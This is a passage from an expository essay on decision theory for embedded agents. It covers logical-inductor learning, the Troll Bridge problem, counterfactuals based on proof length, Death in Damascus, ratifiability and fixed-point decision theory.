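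Suppose one of these traders buys a contract on what taking one box would pay, for 5, and sells a contract on what taking both would pay, for 6. If the agent takes one box, the first contract rises to 10 and the trader gains 5. But the market still uses the physical hypothesis to price the second contract. With p now at 1, that hypothesis implies that taking both boxes would have paid 11, so the trader loses 5 on that contract. If the agent takes both boxes, the first contract falls from 5 to 0 and the second from 6 to 1, so the trader loses 5 on the first, gains 5 on the second, and again breaks even.

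| | Trader's profit if all bets stand | Trader's profit if bets on the other choice are void |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 |

With conditional bets, the contract on the choice the agent didn't make would return everyone's money, and the trader would gain 5 either way. Traders who backed the logical hypothesis would grow rich, and the agent would learn to take one box. With permissive CDT's bets, the physical hypothesis may dominate forever. Demski hasn't proved this, and asks whether a cleverer strategy could still profit.

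He also reports a defence of the agent from Sam, a colleague who once favoured permissive CDT. Sam argues that because the agent takes one box only as an experiment, it might reasonably suspect that the predictor rewards it for experimenting and would leave the box empty if it took one box for its own sake. No experiment could refute that suspicion. Demski replies that an agent should still be able to learn the ordinary 5-and-10 problem by trying both bills, and that a learning rule which protects such suspicions hinders this.

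His reply is persuasive about learning from experience, but conditional bets bring back the earlier difficulty. They let the agent learn from both choices by cancelling every bet on the choice it didn't make, and the same cancellation protected Garrabrant's rich trader. Demski therefore expects that an agent using them would still need something like the chicken rule. Under either kind of bet, the agent can keep a false estimate of an action it never takes. Permissive CDT can also keep a false estimate of an action it takes quite often, because each time it chooses the other action, it reassesses what the first would have paid.

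### Learning models that choose a side

A full mathematical model of a learning agent has to specify whether the agent's actions count as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines evidential and causal agents for a world in which the agent acts, observes the result and acts again. The world has a hidden state, such as the contents of a box or an undiagnosed illness, which may influence both what the agent observes and what it does.

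Everitt and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by having the agent's model give every action a positive probability in every situation. The agent actually chooses by a deterministic rule, so its model of itself is always slightly wrong. They accept this because they want to study errors in planning, not errors in the model. They don't study where the agent would get a good estimate for an action it never takes.

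"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" finds two versions of EDT. An *action-evidential* agent conditions on its next action, while a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. The paper finds only one version of CDT, because interventions, present or future, aren't evidence about the hidden state.

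They separate the two evidential versions with an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have the parasite and lose 10 unless they pay a doctor 4 for a cure. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten. Petting it is worth 1 but is evidence of infection, so neither evidential agent would pet it. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays the 4. The policy-evidential agent takes into account that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one, which healthy agents are more likely to do. This makes it more confident that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't pay for the cure.

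Each theory's predictable behaviour also has drawbacks in longer versions of Newcomb's problem. In one version, someone offers the agent a contract before the prediction that costs $300,000 and fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The CDT agent expects $501,000 if it refuses and $700,000 if it signs, so it signs and then takes one box. Both evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they refuse and expect $990,000. In another version, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing. The evidential agents avoid looking because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents. Looking lowers the expected payoff from $990,000 to $501,000 by the action-evidential calculation, and to $11,000 by the policy-evidential one. The CDT agent is indifferent to looking.

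CDT's advice also depends on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. The modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of anything the agent does or observes. The evidential agents then choose as before, but the CDT agent chooses as the action-evidential one does. Everitt and colleagues say that nobody has a general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state, which is the earlier difficulty about where the causal graph comes from. They judge the theories by the utility their agents get, and conclude that neither is the final answer, because CDT does worse in the Newcomb cases and EDT in the parasite cases.

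*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the action-evidential version because that version allows agents to cooperate in ways that CDT rules out, and because it suits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together by estimating conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

Their agent spreads its belief over many possible *universes*, each of which describes the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. Every action must have a positive probability, a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it, but this doesn't ensure a good estimate in the 5-and-10 problem. If the agent has come to believe in a universe in which it always takes the $5, it must discard that universe when it conditions on taking the $10, and estimate the result from those that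 remain. If only the random universe is left, the estimate reflects the rewards in that universe rather than the value of the bill.

The paper proves that if the agent initially gives the true universe positive probability, its predictions of what actually happens, including its own choices, converge to the truth. The proof doesn't cover what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In reviewing earlier work on learning in games, the paper describes an agent that believes any departure from its current policy would be catastrophic. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never sees evidence against the belief. Such errors do little harm in repeated games where all the players know the payoffs and see each other's moves, because correct beliefs could support any pattern of play that the errors support. This result no longer holds when the agent also has to learn the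 payoffs. The repair to Garrabrant's inductor had the same limit, since it worked only where the agent could prove what the $10 paid.

The results on cooperation start from a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT recommends defecting, which is better by 1 whatever the copy does. An action-evidential agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. More generally, if q is the agent's probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so the agent cooperates when q is above 75%.

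An agent can believe in such a link without reading the other agents' code. If it gives simpler universes a higher starting probability, it already expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because a universe takes less space to describe when its agents share parts of their programs. The paper defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choice is linked to the others', and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. In repeated games, agents that give the true universe positive probability come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. Copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate in one of these equilibria, whereas standard game theory predicts that both players defect. However, the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach a cooperative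 equilibrium.

If two such agents do settle into cooperating, each cooperates because it believes that if it defected, the other would too. Neither ever defects, so neither tests this belief. It is correct for exact copies but may be false for agents that are merely similar, and a false belief would survive because, like the belief that the $10 is worthless, it is never tested. Garrabrant's exploring agent did test it, against an opponent that could imitate the agent but couldn't foresee its experiments, and the agent learned to defect.

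## Does Troll Bridge refute evidential decision theory?

The chicken rule and exploration both keep an agent from being certain that it won't take an action, so that it can sensibly estimate what would happen if it did. Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which these safeguards lead an agent to refuse an action that would have gone well. Demski presented it in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Getting across is worth 10, and staying is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the agent acts on proofs in PA, and crossing counts as dumb if PA is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the agent would find a proof that crossing is safe whether or not it was.

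```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
    if A() = cross, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", return cross
    otherwise, return stay
```

Demski's agent searches for proofs about every pair of action and payoff. This shorter program is equivalent because staying provably yields 0. Like modal UDT, it has the chicken rule built in, because it would cross if PA proved that it won't.

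### The proof that the bridge explodes

Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. The code of A shows that it crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10.
3. PA then proves both that crossing pays −10 and that it pays 10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify that the proof in line 2 exists and that A crosses if it does. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
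5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves X, X is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing pays 10, so the agent stays.

Demski objects to the agent's reasoning. He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision not to cross, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from establishing that.

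A commenter objected that the proof depends on A's default action. If A crossed by default, it could cross without having proved anything, and line 2 would fail. Demski replied that one can then change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent would no longer seem to control arithmetic, but it would still reject crossing on circular grounds. He also finds it worrying that an agent's good sense should depend on its default action.

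### An agent that weighs the odds

An EDT agent can take a calculated risk without a proof that the bridge is safe, so one would expect it to cross if it thinks its logic is probably sound. In Demski's second version, the agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. If P(cross) is zero, it crosses, and if P(stay) is zero, it stays. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher evidential expectation, and stays if the expectations are equal. If the agent crosses because P(cross) is zero, the troll blows up the bridge.

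1. Suppose PA proves X. The agent then gives probability zero to crossing and getting anything other than −10.
2. If P(cross) is above zero, E[U | cross] is −10. Staying is worth 0, so the agent stays.
3. So if the agent crosses, P(cross) must be zero. The troll punishes crossing for that reason, so the agent gets −10.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that if PA proves X, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

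The agent is therefore certain that crossing would bring −10, and it stays.

The size of the loss doesn't affect the agent's choice. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would compare −0.000001 with 0 in line 2 and still stay. An agent that weighed the risk would cross if it thought the chance of getting across safely was more than about one in ten million, since the gain would be ten million times the loss.

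The agent may be 99% sure that it won't have to use the chicken rule, but that doesn't help, because it conditions on crossing and has proved that it would cross only by using that rule. Here the choice is wrong as well as the reasoning. Although nothing is wrong with the agent's logic, it gives up 10 to avoid an explosion that wouldn't have happened.

### Would experience help?

A troll that punishes crossing for dumb reasons should also punish an agent that crosses at random to see that the bridge holds, since that agent isn't crossing because it is a good idea. Demski supports this by turning the chicken rule into exploration in small steps. At first the agent takes an action if it has proved that it won't, then if it gives the action probability zero, then if that probability is below some small ε, and finally at random with probability ε.

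Suppose, then, that the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses either while exploring or because P(cross) is zero. If PA proves X for a particular day, the agent knows that crossing will bring −10 and staying 0. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent then crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes every time, so its experience agrees with the proof.

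A logical inductor takes time to find proofs. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses one may cross for a long time, getting 10 on each ordinary crossing and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Its record of safe crossings can't outweigh the proof, because the market soon gives a proved sentence a probability close to 1.

Demski states this result without giving the details. A commenter pointed out that for an agent that finds only some proofs, the box has to mean "the agent finds a proof", which the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover. Demski replied that Critch's bounded version should cover this, with some extra assumptions about how the agent searches for proofs.

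Another forum post, *passing troll bridge*, gets an agent of this kind to cross by changing the market. In a standard inductor, traders can make free money by buying huge numbers of shares in any sentence that has a proof, so they quickly push its price up. The post limits how many shares a trader can move at a time. A rich trader that favours crossing can then counter the traders who buy X because it has a proof. It therefore no longer follows that the agent would stay if X were provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But the change also lets some fast traders exploit the market by placing rapidly growing bets on sentences that are already settled.

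Demski finds this interesting but unprincipled. Following proofs more closely normally improves an agent's beliefs, but here it would make the agent's choice much worse. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he looks instead for an agent that gives every proved sentence probability 1 and still crosses.

### Is it the smoking lesion again?

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The two problems match closely.

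| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Action that the fault encourages | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault brings | Cancer | An explosion |
| Advice from conditioning on the action | Don't smoke | Don't cross |

The usual defences of EDT in the smoking case don't work for Troll Bridge. The tickle defence relies on self-knowledge, but the agent at the bridge can't use its own logic to check that this logic is consistent. The correlation also wouldn't disappear if everyone followed EDT, because the agent proves it from its own code, and the proof depends on the agent following EDT.

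Troll Bridge is also a harder case for EDT than the fork in the road, where an evidentialist could blame the agent's starting belief for the bad choice. At the bridge, Löb's theorem implies that every agent of this type that respects logic ends up certain that crossing is bad, whatever it believed at first.

The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because smoking is better for the agent whether or not she has the lesion, while crossing is better only if the agent's logic is sound. Since crossing gains 10 if the logic is sound and loses 10 if it isn't, an agent that thinks its logic is probably faulty should stay, even according to CDT. Demski accepts that refusing to cross would be fine if the agent seriously doubted PA. So the problem counts against EDT only because the agent refuses however small its doubts are.

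### Could refusing be sane?

The first comment under Demski's post restates the agent's reasoning so that it sounds sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the bridge blows up and the agent should not cross.

This defence seems right for the program A. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof of safety, and any such proof would be a sign that PA is inconsistent. The argument relies only on Gödel's theorem and the agent's code, and never assumes that crossing is bad. But the defence doesn't help the EDT agent, which could cross because the odds looked good, without having proved anything. Demski similarly could see himself deciding that the proof-based agent is sane, but he thinks the probabilistic one is completely wrong.

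Demski uses chess to explain what he thinks is wrong with it. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by exposing her queen. She reasons that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she keeps her queen protected. A commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly treat an odd move as a sign of a bad day and expect more mistakes. Demski agreed, but only if the player has some other reason to think the move is poor. Her reasoning is circular if she thinks the move is poor only because she expects to play badly afterwards, and expects that only because the move is poor. The EDT agent's reasoning seems circular in the same way, because its only evidence that crossing is a mistake is a proof that starts by assuming that such a proof exists.

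Another commenter defended the agent's certainty by saying that an agent that uses PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent. If the agent's code implies that it won't do something and the agent does it anyway, then PA is inconsistent, and in that sense the agent controls whether PA is inconsistent. The commenter said that anyone who dislikes this result should give the agent a different logic. Demski objects that the agent expects the bridge to collapse only because it expects this, and that thinking this way leads to poor results, though he doesn't find the idea of such control absurd.

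A third suggestion was that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the proof. It could reason that it is generally sensible, conclude that it will be fine, and cross. If it has already found the proof, it could go back to its earlier beliefs and avoid that line of thought. Demski replied that ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it can compare them, so an agent that stops halfway is using some other theory, which nobody has yet specified. The proof is also short, so the agent may find it before deciding to stop, and an agent that stops very early will choose badly in other problems because its first estimates are unreliable.

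### Is the problem fair?

The forum post *musings on exploration* defends EDT by arguing that Troll Bridge is rigged. The troll targets exploration, and one can design a similar troll for almost any learning algorithm. Some algorithms deliberately overestimate actions they haven't tried, and others add a bonus for the information an action would bring. A troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is high, and the agent will learn not to cross. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever she felt like trying something unusual to see what would happen.

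The post's author thought *Thompson sampling* might be immune. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and does what would be best if it were true. A commenter replied that this is random too, and the author agreed that one could design a troll for it. The post concludes that nobody should expect good results in a world that punishes random experiments, because such experiments are so important for learning what causes what.

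This is a good objection to versions of the problem where the troll punishes an agent for exploring. Demski largely agrees with it and, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, gives two tests for a "real Troll Bridge".

The first test requires the agent to refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs. A simple learner estimates each action's value from past rewards, without logical reasoning. If the troll punishes only exploration, an initially optimistic learner crosses every day and gets 10. A pessimistic one crosses only when it explores, and the explosions confirm its pessimism. This version fails the test because the outcome depends on the starting belief.

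Every such learner would fail if the troll also blew up the bridge under any agent without a record of safe crossings. No agent could then build up a record, because its first crossing would end in an explosion. But this version doesn't pass Demski's second test, which requires that all would be well if the agent just crossed. He compares a learner that stays away from this bridge to someone who doesn't put his hand in a fire that has burned him every time.

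The version with the EDT agent and no exploration passes both tests. The agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and if it crossed because it expected a good result, it would get 10. The charge of unfairness is also weaker here. An agent that explores will sometimes trigger a troll that punishes exploration, and the damage is real. But an agent with sound logic never has to carry out the chicken rule, so the troll never blows anything up, and the agent misses out on the 10 only because of what it expects.

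Evidentialists can't respond by dropping the chicken rule, because without it the agent is vulnerable to the spurious proofs that made it take the $5. Demski says these are much more common than Troll Bridge. He suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might solve the problem, or that Troll Bridge may be too hard and people should accept that agents will fail it.

### Judging counterfactuals by proof length

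Eisenstat originally designed Troll Bridge as an objection to one such account. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that when "if A, then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A, then not B", B would be true if A were. The conjecture gives the right answer in the 5-and-10 problem with the chicken rule, because the straightforward proof that taking the $10 yields 10 is shorter than any spurious proof about taking it.

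Eisenstat gives a simplified version of his objection in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent.
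2. The agent took action 1, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and so that PA is consistent.
4. This means that if one adds the supposition in line 1 to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that theory is inconsistent.
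5. So PA refutes the supposition. In other words, it proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

PA doesn't prove the opposite conditional, so the conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1, and that arithmetic would then be inconsistent. Intuitively, the agent would get 10, since arithmetic is consistent whatever the agent does. Even someone who doubts this intuition should hesitate to be certain of the opposite.

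The conjecture also fails when both conditionals have proofs. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n, PA can prove that action 1 yields 10 through a step-by-step computation showing that the agent takes action 2. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only logarithmically with n, so for large n the wrong conditional has a much shorter proof.

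Eisenstat traces the error to line 2, which reasons from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is valid, but he calls it "causally backwards". An intervention would cut the link between the search and the action, but logic has no agreed equivalent of an intervention.

People have kept trying to base logical counterfactuals on proof length. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the idea into a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible worlds. But a definite answer can be wrong, as the original conjecture's was in Eisenstat's example.

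### How a causal agent crosses

Eisenstat's diagnosis is one a causal decision theorist would give. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* put it in terms of two points of view. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees the agent start to cross should expect an explosion, because the agent would cross only if its logic were faulty. But an agent that is still deciding should consider only what crossing would cause.

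A CDT agent treats the consistency of PA as something its choice can't affect. If it assigns a 1% probability to PA being inconsistent, the causal expectation of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it crosses and gets 10. Unlike the EDT agent, it responds to the stakes and the odds. With these payoffs, it would stay if it thought PA was more likely to be inconsistent than consistent.

The proof of X fails for an agent that uses Demski's permissive CDT. The proof requires that the agent stay if PA proves that crossing brings −10. Such a proof would lower the evidential expectation of crossing, but permissive CDT doesn't require the agent to turn a proved conditional into a counterfactual, so the agent can still expect 10 from crossing. It crosses for a good reason, the bridge holds, and X is false. X therefore doesn't follow from its own provability, and Löb's theorem can't be used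 to prove it.

According to Demski, Eisenstat first presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT for this reason. Demski long resisted the argument because he thought a causal theory would need to say which logical counterfactuals are correct, and nobody knew how to do that. He later realised that Eisenstat didn't think the theory needed this, and saw counterfactuals as just a more general framework than conditional probabilities, which people need to express what they see as the right reasoning about the bridge. Eisenstat has since moved towards a theory closer to EDT because of an argument that agents with CDT's expectations can lose money.

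One commenter tried to extend the problem to CDT by having the troll blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactuals conflict with what it has proved. Demski replied that this troll punishes everyone who doesn't reason as EDT does. EDT agents don't cross either, so nobody can get across, and the problem fails his second test.

The same commenter was uneasy about an agent that would cross even after proving that crossing is disastrous, since it might ignore proofs elsewhere too. Demski accepts this because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will fail at the bridge, so any solution must let expectations differ from proofs in some case. Here the conflict is only hypothetical. Because the agent would ignore a proof that crossing is disastrous, no such proof exists, and its evidential expectation of crossing can also be 10.

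Permissive CDT allows an agent to cross the bridge but doesn't require it to. An agent that starts out believing that crossing would bring −10 doesn't cross and gets 0. As with its false belief about the $10, it never finds out that it was wrong.

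## What should an agent do when the best action depends on what it expects to do?

An agent can have trouble choosing when someone has predicted its choice, even if all its counterfactuals are sensible. What the agent expects to do is evidence about what was predicted, and the best action depends on what was predicted.

Let q be the agent's credence that it will take a particular action. A decision theory makes a recommendation for each value of q, and the agent can settle only on a value that is consistent with the resulting recommendation. Such a value is a self-confirming belief, or a *fixed point*, the mathematical term for a value that a function maps to itself. In some problems, whenever the agent is certain what it will do, the theory recommends doing something else. In others, several beliefs are self-confirming, and some are much worse for the agent than others.

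### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a problem in which being certain of what you will do always gives you a reason to do something else. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city where he will wait, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. Suppose that surviving adds 100 to her utility and making the trip subtracts 1.

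| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| She goes to Aleppo | 99 | −1 |

Let q be her credence that she will go. Since Death predicts perfectly, q is also her credence that he is waiting in Aleppo. The causal expectations are

stay: 100q
go: 99(1 − q) − q = 99 − 100q.

Staying and going have equal expected utility only when q is 0.495. Under CDT, going is better by 99 to 0 if she is sure she will stay, and staying is better by 100 to −1 if she is sure she will go.

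EDT has no such difficulty. Given that she stays, she dies and gets 0, and given that she goes, she dies and has also paid for the trip, so she stays. A causal decision theorist will object that once she decides to stay, she is sure Death will be in her city, and a trip costing 1 would save her life. The evidentialist replies that everyone who makes the trip dies too.

### When does a fixed point exist?

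If we plot CDT's recommended probability of going against q, a fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal. In Death in Damascus, the graph stays at 1 until q reaches 0.495 and then drops to 0, so it jumps over the diagonal.

A continuous graph would have to meet the diagonal somewhere, because it would start on or above it at q = 0 and end on or below it at q = 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of actions. Every continuous function that takes a probability distribution over the actions and returns one has a fixed point.

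CDT's recommendations aren't continuous, because they switch abruptly between actions. Kakutani's theorem covers this case by letting the function return a set of values instead of just one. Each set must be non-empty and contain everything between any two of its members, and the graph must contain its own limit points. When q is 0.495, both actions are equally good, so CDT allows any probability from 0 to 1 of going to Aleppo. This adds a vertical line to the graph where the jump was, and the line crosses the diagonal at a fixed point of 0.495. To act on it, the traveller must randomise, going to Aleppo with a probability of 49.5%.

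Whether randomising helps her depends on what Death can foresee. If he foresees how her coin will land, she dies anyway and loses an average of 0.495 on travel. If he foresees only the probabilities and uses the same probabilities to choose his own city at random, she survives about half the time and her average payoff is 49.5.

### Ratifiable choices and gradual deliberation

Richard Jeffrey wanted evidentialists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023) writes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Jeffrey proposed that an agent should judge her options as she expects to judge them once she has decided. An action is *ratifiable* if it still looks causally best on the assumption that she has decided on it.

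The test separates the decision from the act. An agent who has decided to take only the opaque box is nearly sure that it holds the million, and would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. An agent who has decided to take both expects the opaque box to be empty, and would lose $1,000 by leaving the other one. Taking both is therefore the only ratifiable choice here, while in Death in Damascus neither staying nor going is ratifiable.

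Brian Skyrms modelled how such an agent deliberates. She works out the expected utilities using her current credences about what she will do, becomes a little more inclined towards the better option, then recalculates. If the traveller uses CDT and starts with q at 0.2, staying is worth 20 and going 79, so she leans towards going. At 0.6, staying is worth 60 and going 39, so she leans back towards staying. If she adjusts continuously, q settles at 0.495, where neither option looks better.

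*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent may take one of three boxes. A demon has filled the red and green boxes according to its prediction.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely, red has the highest causal expectation, about £103. But as she becomes more confident that she will choose red, she also becomes more confident that the demon predicted red, and green starts to look better. If she then leans too far towards green, red looks better again. If she deliberates gradually, she ends up with a credence of 2/3 that she will choose red and 1/3 that she will choose green, when both have a causal expectation of £110. An EDT agent compares £120, £70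 and £100 and takes red. If the demon is always right, even about random choices, she gets £120, while someone who randomised with the causal agent's probabilities would average about £103.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision. He thinks this counts against standard EDT but not standard CDT, though he considers unstable cases like Death in Damascus a problem for CDT. His solution is a *deliberational decision theory* in which the agent deliberates until she reaches an equilibrium, which may be a mixture of acts.

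James Joyce also has the agent deliberate until she reaches an equilibrium. But as Khan explains, all the traveller's options then have the same expected utility, so Joyce permits any of them. The mixture is special only because it is the one choice she wouldn't want to change after making it, and she can choose it only if she has a suitable random device. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's approach miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

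Andy Egan's Psychopath Button is a hard test for both views. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he much prefers living to getting rid of them, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to him if he survives and −90 if it kills him, and that not pressing is worth 0. He starts out fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, so CDT recommends pressing. As he leans towards pressing, he becomes more suspicious that he is one, and when he thinks this is 10% likely, he is indifferent.

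This answers the charge that CDT unequivocally recommends that Paul press, because that advice relied on beliefs he held before he finished deliberating. But if every option is permissible at equilibrium, he may still press. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, CDT apparently rules out both options in unstable problems, but most people want it to rule out exactly one in Paul's case. *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed with Egan that pressing is irrational. EDT also implies this.

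### Can deliberation reconcile the two theories?

Skyrms found that gradual deliberation doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who starts undecided probably ends up taking one box. Huttegger later changed the model so that the correlation between act and prediction also fades during deliberation. This extends the tickle defence by having the agent gain the necessary self-knowledge gradually as she deliberates.

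In Newcomb's problem, the agent starts with a 99% chance of getting the million given that she takes one box, and a 1% chance given that she takes both. These two figures move towards each other as she deliberates. Once they are less than 0.1 percentage points apart, the extra $1,000 is worth more than the remaining difference in her chance of getting the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The path the figures take doesn't matter, as long as they eventually meet.

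Khan shows that this doesn't work in Death in Damascus. Let *s* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays, and *g* the probability that he is there given that she goes. The evidential expectation of staying is 100*s* and that of going is 99 − 100*g*, so she prefers to stay if *s* + *g* is above 0.99 and to go if it is below.

The natural way to bring s and g together is to move each the same distance, since there is no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then stays the same, so her starting point determines where she ends up. With a perfect predictor, s is 0 and g is 1. They meet at 0.5, and she ends up certain to stay. If Death is right about 99% of people who stay but only 97% of people who go, s + g is 0.98, and she ends up certain to go. She reaches the causal answer of 0.495 only if she starts with exactly that credence in going and a sum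 of exactly 0.99. Other ways of bringing s and g together could lead her there, but only if s and g moved at just the right speed, and Khan considers such a reconciliation contrived.

The evidentialist's final beliefs are also strange. With a perfect predictor, she is certain that she will stay but thinks there is only an even chance that Death foresaw it. Learning about her own motives gives her no reason to trust Death's predictions less. Huttegger accepts that the correlation may survive if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does, but he regards such cases as less natural for decision theory.

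### Too many self-confirming beliefs

Suppose an agent can go left or right. A perfect predictor has put $5 on the left if it predicted the agent would go left, or $10 on the right if it predicted right, and nothing on the other side. The problem has the same form as Fusco's example of the free bus to Secaucus.

Let q be the agent's credence that it will go right. The causal expectation of going right is 10q and that of going left is 5(1 − q). These are equal when q is 1/3.

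| Credence in going right | Causal expectation of left | Causal expectation of right | Where deliberation leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 1.00 | Left, for $5 |
| 0.3 | 3.50 | 3.00 | Left, for $5 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | No change |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 4.00 | Right, for $10 |

A CDT agent that starts with a probability below 1/3 of going right becomes more and more confident that it will go left, and takes the $5. Ratifiability doesn't help, because both choices are ratifiable. An agent that has decided to go left expects $5 there and nothing on the right.

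A causal decision theorist can fairly say that this agent makes no mistake when it acts, because the $10 isn't there and going right would get it nothing. On this defence, the agent's starting credence is at fault. But the prediction depends only on what the agent will do, so before it deliberates, the agent has no independent evidence for a low q. CDT could add a rule that the agent should choose its best ratifiable option. Under this rule, the agent should go right because agents that go right find $10 there, which is EDT's reason for going right.

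An EDT agent compares $10 given right with $5 given left, and goes right for any q above zero. If q is exactly zero, the value of going right is undefined, as in the original 5-and-10 problem. At the fork with the cosmic rays, by contrast, EDT could get stuck on the worse road while CDT took the better one. The results differ because a rare choice of the right-hand road was evidence of damage at the fork, whereas here it is evidence that the predictor expected that choice.

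EDT's success therefore depends on the predictor foreseeing even rare choices. Suppose the predictor knows only the agent's habits, and an agent that habitually goes left occasionally goes right by mistake. When it does, it finds nothing, so the evidential expectation of going right is 0 and EDT also recommends left.

### Choosing what to believe

One response is to let the agent choose among its self-confirming beliefs directly. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Scott Garrabrant named and developed with Sam Eisenstat, Demski and others, does this. The agent starts with a function b instead of a fixed set of probabilities. For any probabilities p that the agent might adopt, b(p) gives the probabilities that events would have if it adopted them. If nothing in the world responds to the agent's beliefs, b returns the same answer whatever p is. The agent then follows two rules:

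1. It may adopt p only if b(p) = p.
2. Among the probabilities that pass this test, it adopts those that give it the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that something passes.

FixDT doesn't need a separate list of actions, because it treats an action as an event that responds to the agent's beliefs. Suppose a robot's arm takes the $10 whenever the robot's credence that it will do so is above 1/2, and otherwise takes the $5. If the robot is certain it will take a particular bill, its arm takes that bill, so either certainty would be correct. The robot expects $10 under the first belief and $5 under the second, so it adopts the first and its arm takes the $10. It assesses each bill using a belief on which it is certain to take that bill, so it never divides by a probability of zero.

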